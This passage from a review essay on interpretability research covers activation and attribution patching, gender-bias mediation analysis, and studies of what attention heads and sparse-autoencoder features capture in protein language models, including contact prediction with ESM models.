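Patching can mislead even when used only to find which components matter. A value copied from one sentence may put the model in a state that no real sentence would produce. A component can also look unimportant because another does the same job. Mueller and colleagues describe attention heads that compensate when researchers disable another head. They add that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a large effect on gendered pronouns doesn't show that a neuron is specific to gender.

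For large models, attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses the model's gradients to estimate the effects of all the components at once. It is not always accurate, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) still treats activation patching as the standard for checking it.

Researchers now also have a shared benchmark for these methods, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which covers four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that optimize a whole set of components together were best at finding the parts of a model that matter for a task. A separate test measured how well methods locate concepts. There, features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's internal values into more meaningful parts, did no better than plain neurons. This result gives some support to the units that Vig and colleagues chose in 2020. *Findings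 of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out components with unstable effects helped in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark.

Yan and colleagues revisited the gender-bias experiments with the same datasets and a similar bias ratio. They compared ranking heads by their individual effects with a new method that searches for the best set. On Winobias, the best 10% of heads in GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.108 when chosen by ranking and 0.109 when chosen by the new search. This fits the original finding that the heads work largely independently. In the newer Llama-3.2-1B, ranking gave 0.279 and the new search gave 0.752, and the gap grew as the sets got larger. Testing one head at a time can therefore miss much of the effect in a newer model, even though it worked well on GPT-2 small.

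### Reducing the bias

Vig and colleagues did not try to remove the bias they had located, although one reviewer asked whether their method could help build a model without it. Later researchers have tried to reduce such bias. According to *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), Chintam and colleagues (2023) used mediation analysis and other methods to find biased attention heads, then proposed retraining a small part of the model. Yan and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues (2024) also used mediation analysis to find the components that contributed most to gender bias, then intervened on those components.

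Hase's result suggests that the parts with the largest effects may not be the best ones to alter, which is a reason to test such changes against the same changes made elsewhere in the model. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies mediation analysis to gender bias in models that process images and text, warns that its measurements "do not prescribe which components should be modified". Such changes could also damage useful abilities. For example, head 5-10 in GPT-2 small appears to help the model work out whom a pronoun refers to, so disabling it might weaken the stereotype but also make the model worse at understanding pronouns.

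## What attention picks out in protein models

Vig's third project moved from English to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Each of the 20 common amino acids has its own letter, such as P for proline and C for cysteine. A language model can treat this string as a sentence and learn to fill in missing letters, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words.

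A person can guess what an attention line from *She* to *nurse* means, but a line between two amino acids in a protein is much harder to interpret. Vig and colleagues therefore compared attention with properties that biologists had already recorded for thousands of proteins.

### Contacts, binding sites, modifications and substitutions

A protein folds into a three-dimensional shape, which can bring together amino acids from distant parts of the chain. Two amino acids are in contact if they are at least 6 positions apart in the sequence but within 8 angstroms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other in the folded protein.

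A binding site is a place where a protein attaches to another molecule. Some HIV drugs block the binding site of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme the virus needs to replicate. A post-translational modification is a chemical change to an amino acid after the cell has built the protein, such as the addition of a phosphate group.

A substitution matrix scores how readily one amino acid can replace another without damaging the protein. Isoleucine and valine, for example, are chemically similar and often replace each other. The study used BLOSUM62, a matrix that biologists derived from aligned sequences of related proteins.

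The models learned only to predict amino acids, and their training data included no structures and none of these labels. Contacts could still help with prediction, because amino acids that touch often have to fit together. If one changes, the other may have to change too, so knowing one helps predict the other.

### Counting the strong links

For each head, Vig and colleagues took all the attention weights above 0.3 and calculated the share that fell on a given property:

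$$p(f) = \frac{\sum f(i,j)\,[\alpha_{i,j} > 0.3]}{\sum [\alpha_{i,j} > 0.3]}$$

Both sums run over every pair of amino acids in every protein. The square bracket is 1 when the attention weight from amino acid *i* to amino acid *j* exceeds 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and $f(i,j)$ is 1 when the pair has the property. If 200 of a head's weights exceed 0.3 and 90 of those are between amino acids in contact, its score is 90/200, or 45%. Contacts make up 1.3% of all pairs, so 200 random pairs would include two or three. For a property of a single amino acid, such as being in a binding site, $f$ depends only on *j*, the amino acid that receives the attention.

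The threshold is strict. The weights from one amino acid sum to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3.

The researchers ran five models on 5,000 sequences per dataset. They excluded attention to the special tokens that mark the ends of the sequence, and any head with fewer than 100 strong links. A model with hundreds of heads will produce some high scores by chance, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cut-off by the number of heads. With 144 heads, a cut-off of 0.05 becomes about 0.00035.

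The researchers also made a control without any learned patterns by shuffling the trained models' attention weights, so that each amino acid kept the same set of weights but the positions they applied to were random. They couldn't use models with random weights or a model trained on shuffled sequences, because neither produced any attention weights above 0.3.

### What the heads attend to

| Model | Heads | Training sequences (millions) | Contacts, best head | Binding sites, best head | Binding sites, average head |
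|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 144 | 31 | 44.7% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 216 | 55.7% | over 50% | 19.8% |
| ProtBert | 480 | 216 | 58.5% | 50.7% | 16.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 2,100 | 63.2% | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 216 | 44.5% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| Background rate | | | 1.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In every model, the heads that match contacts best are in the deepest layers. ProtBert-BFD has the highest score. It is the same size as ProtBert, so its larger training set may explain the difference between them.

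Binding sites attract attention in most layers. ProtAlbert has 22 heads that put over half of their strong attention on binding sites, but it reuses the same parameters in every layer, so some of the 22 may be the same learned head repeated across layers. Vig and colleagues suggest that binding sites are useful to a model because they change little as a protein evolves, and so indicate which family the protein belongs to. They could not explain why ProtXLNet, which differs from the other models in both design and training task, attends to binding sites much less.

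The result for modifications is the most lopsided. Head 11-6 of TapeBert puts 64% of its strong attention on modified positions, which make up only 0.8% of the data. But it also puts 83.2% of its attention on cysteine, against a background frequency of 1.3%. The head may simply attend to cysteines, which cells often modify by linking them in pairs. Comparing its attention to modified and unmodified cysteines would help settle this.

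Many other heads favour one amino acid. In TapeBert, head 1-11 puts 98.3% of its attention on proline, and 16 of the 20 amino acids each get more than a quarter of at least one head's attention.

To see whether these preferences reflect chemistry, the researchers measured how much attention each amino acid received from each head, then correlated these values for every pair of amino acids. Two amino acids score high if the same heads attend to both. Across all pairs, these scores correlated with BLOSUM62, a standard matrix of amino acid substitution scores, at 0.73 in TapeBert and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the other models. With shuffled attention, the correlation was close to zero in four models and 0.21 in ProtXLNet. The models had therefore learned, from sequences alone, much of what biologists know about which amino acids are interchangeable.

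### Probes and attention disagree about depth

Vig and colleagues also trained two kinds of probe on TapeBert to predict contacts. One used the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the amino acids after each layer. The other used the attention weights of all the heads in a layer. The embedding probe improved gradually over many layers, whereas most of the contact information in the attention weights was in the last one or two layers.

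Probing embeddings and probing attention weights can give different results. An embedding accumulates information across layers, so it can hold information from earlier layers that the current layer does not use. Attention weights show only which positions a layer draws on. A researcher who probed only the embeddings would conclude that contacts become gradually more important with depth, and would miss the sudden change in attention near the final layer.

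### ProVis

The team built ProVis to show whether a head connects amino acids that touch, which lines between two columns of letters, as in BertViz, would not show. ProVis draws attention as orange lines on a three-dimensional model of the folded protein and leaves out weights below 0.1.

In one example, head 12-4 of TapeBert links positions 117 and 157 of an artificial barrel-shaped protein, which are 40 places apart in the chain but close together in the fold. In another, head 7-1 concentrates on position 27 of HIV-1 protease, where drugs bind. Vig and colleagues chose both heads because they already scored well against the recorded data, so the pictures illustrate the statistics but add no independent evidence. They also hoped ProVis would help find patterns that biologists have not yet labelled, and it could be more useful for that.

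### How far to trust the percentages

The reported scores depend on the minimum attention weight counted. Salesforce's 2020 blog post, *(Re)Discovering Protein Structure and Function Through Language Modeling*, gives head 12-4 a score of 76% on contacts, compared with 44.7% in the final paper. The blog post counted only weights above 0.9. It also reports that the head's attention weight roughly equals the probability of a contact, so a higher cut-off produces a higher score. Both figures are correct, but each needs to be read with its threshold.

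These figures also describe only the best head in each model, out of 144 to 768. The Bonferroni correction makes it unlikely that these results are due to chance, but the best head may not be typical of the rest.

Distance along the chain is a more serious problem. Amino acids a few places apart are more likely to touch than those at opposite ends, so a head that always attended eight places back could score above both the 1.3% background and the shuffled control without reflecting how the protein folds. Head 4-11 in GPT-2 scored well on grammar for a similar reason. A fairer control would compare each strong link with random pairs the same distance apart along the chain.

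Finally, the evidence is only correlational. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, repeats the percentages but cautions that they don't prove a model relies on structure for its predictions.

### From attention maps to a contact predictor

If attention contains the contacts, it should be possible to predict them from it. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) did this within months of Vig's protein study, in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, and cited his study as having suggested the possibility. Both papers appeared at ICLR 2021.

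Their main model, ESM-1b, has 660 heads. For each head, they averaged the attention in the two directions between each pair of amino acids, then subtracted the value expected from each position's overall attention. Suppose a pair has a value of 0.30, its two positions average 0.10 and 0.12, and the whole map averages 0.05. The expected value is 0.10 × 0.12 / 0.05, or 0.24, which leaves 0.06 as a sign of a specific link between the two amino acids.

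A simple classifier then learned how much weight to give each head, using just 20 proteins with known structures. It used 102 of the 660 heads. For each of 14,842 test proteins, the researchers took as many predictions as the protein had amino acids and counted how many were right. The figures below include only pairs at least 24 positions apart.

| Method | Correct long-range contacts |
|---|---|
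| ESM-1b, all heads available | 41.1% |
| ESM-1b, average of the top ten heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| Gremlin, best available alignments | 39.3% |
| Gremlin, ESM-1b's training data | 31.3% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 34.1% |
| TapeBert | 11.2% |

Gremlin is a standard method that lines up related proteins and looks for positions that change together. ESM-1b slightly outperformed Gremlin, although it used only one sequence at a time. The 20 structures contributed little to this result, since a classifier trained on Gremlin's predictions instead of the structures still reached 39.9%.

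This result largely answers the concern about distance. ESM-1b's best head does well on pairs at least 24 positions apart, where attending to near neighbours doesn't help.

TapeBert, the model Vig and colleagues studied most closely, scored low in Rao and colleagues' evaluation. This doesn't contradict the 44.7% Vig and colleagues reported, because their measure lets a head limit its strong links to places where it has a clear preference, while Rao and colleagues required a full set of predictions for every protein. A strong link from head 12-4 is a good sign of a contact, but TapeBert's attention misses most of the contacts in a fold.

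### Statistics or physics?

A model that predicts contacts might have learned something about the physics of folding, or it might have memorized which patterns tend to occur together. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) concluded that memorization better explains the predictions of ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b.

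The researchers first looked at 18 protein variants that lack part of the chain. One is a version of myoglobin without two of its helices, which would leave water-repelling amino acids exposed. This fragment probably doesn't keep its normal shape, but structure predictors, including one built on ESM-2, gave it almost the same shape as in the full protein. AlphaFold2, which works from alignments of related proteins, did the same. They had no experimental structures for these variants, so this part of the argument rests on what is physically plausible.

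They then changed each amino acid in a protein to every alternative and recorded how ESM-2's predictions changed at all the other positions. If changing position 20 strongly affects the prediction at position 90, the model treats the two as linked. This method, the categorical Jacobian, needs no training on known structures. On 1,431 proteins, 80% of its top long-range predictions were correct, compared with 67% for a simple statistical model of related sequences. The links it found also resembled those in the statistical model.

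In a third experiment, the researchers hid all of a protein except two 11-letter segments that touch in the fold, then gradually revealed more. For segments with centres 15 positions apart, ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts once it was given about 16 letters on the outer side of each. Revealing neighbouring letters was roughly three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. Recovery was often sudden. In a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 recovered none of one contact with 13 letters revealed on each side and all of it with 14. ESM-2 seems to recognize pairs of local patterns and look up how they usually fit together, although Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that it also stores some complete folds.

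Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested the comparison with statistical models by renaming the amino acids. They gave each of the 20 a consistent new letter, so every leucine might become a tryptophan. The same positions still vary together, so a method that uses only those statistics predicts the same contacts as before. ESM-2, however, kept only 1.5% of its predicted contacts on average. When the swaps stayed within groups of similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%, although these swaps changed only 15 of the 20 letters. The similarities that Vig and colleagues found in attention therefore seem to affect a model's predictions, at least in ESM-2.

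One objection is that the model's contacts may get worse because renamed proteins look unlike anything in its training data. Batra and Keluskar reply that the sequences stopped becoming less familiar to the model after about six letters had changed, while its contacts kept getting worse. This weakens the objection, but unfamiliarity and lost contacts were still strongly correlated.

Their result fits Zhang's account quite well, because a model that looks up memorized patterns should fail when the letters in those patterns change. The result counts against the stronger claim that these models work out from the input itself which positions vary together. MSA Transformer could do this because it receives a whole set of related sequences, but it kept only 14.7% of its contacts.

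### Attention against the newer method

The categorical Jacobian is slow because a protein of 300 amino acids takes 5,701 runs of the model, one for the original and 19 for each position. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, returned to attention and averaged the ten best heads of ESM-2 from a single run, using only ten labelled proteins to choose them.

The test used 29 other proteins that were unlike those in the model's training data. Averaging the heads got 45.9% of the top long-range predictions right, compared with 36.9% for the categorical Jacobian and 39.6% for the best single head.

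Both methods had scored 30 to 36 points higher on an older benchmark that overlaps with the training data. Some of the drop may be because the new proteins are harder, but memorization could account for much of it. Memorization could also have affected Vig's percentages, since his team did not separate proteins the models had trained on from those they had not.

Thorstenson also found that the signal almost disappears in two models that process proteins from left to right, as GPT-2 processes text. The larger model's best head scored 19.3% on the older benchmark, compared with 67.8% for ESM-2. All five of Vig's models learned from context on both sides, so his results may not extend to protein models in general.

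### Features instead of heads

Since 2024, much of the work on protein models has moved from attention to the features that sparse autoencoders extract. According to *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Simon and Zou used InterPLM to find thousands of features in ESM-2 that match known concepts, such as binding sites, and these features captured the concepts far better than single neurons did. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 features from a newer model, including 2,984 for binding sites and 698 for modifications. GPT-5 labelled the features, so these counts depend on its judgement.

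Features can separate concepts that a single attention head combines. Head 11-6, for example, scores highly on cysteine, modifications and binding sites. But Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, say that single features still often mix several concepts, and propose using biological labels to guide the training. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, used a different kind of network and got better results than InterPLM on yes-or-no concepts. They attribute most of the gain to concentrating existing information in single units.

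*Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), a review, reports that in another project, InterProt, features for particular protein families were most prominent in the early to middle layers and declined later. A protein's family is a high-level property, so the tendency of deeper layers to handle higher-level properties, which Vig and colleagues saw for contacts in TapeBert, is not a general rule.

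### Interventions in protein models

Finding a feature for binding sites still shows only a correlation. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (August 2025), Nainani, Reimer and colleagues applied activation patching to InterProt's features, citing the gender-bias study for the method. They used the sudden jumps Zhang and colleagues had discovered. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, revealing two more amino acids raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. The researchers copied feature values from the failed run into the successful one to see which features the prediction depended on.

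Only 2,401 of roughly 11 million combinations of feature and position were needed to preserve 70% of the score. Early features responded to short patterns, such as an isoleucine two places further on. These activated later features that respond to whole domains, which are sections that recur across many proteins. Blocking the connections between the two groups confirmed that the later features depended on the earlier ones. This suggests a possible mechanism for Zhang's idea of looking up patterns, but the study covers only two proteins. In the second, the part of one layer that the features failed to capture was enough by itself to produce a score of 0.59, compared with 0.86 for the intact model.

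Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, including Belinkov, studied how two newer models fill in a missing amino acid when the same segment appears twice in a protein (*Induction Meets Biology*, 2026). They estimated each component's effect with a form of attribution patching, and found 149 heads in the model ESM-3 that consistently mattered. Of these, 43 favour particular amino acids, like many of the heads in Vig's study. A much smaller group are induction heads, which find the matching position in the other copy.

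The induction heads had nearly five times as much direct influence on the output as the heads that favour particular amino acids. Those preferences played only a minor part in this task, although they are easy to see in an attention map. Many of the important neurons responded to groups of amino acids that are interchangeable under BLOSUM62, and these neurons mattered most in the early layers.
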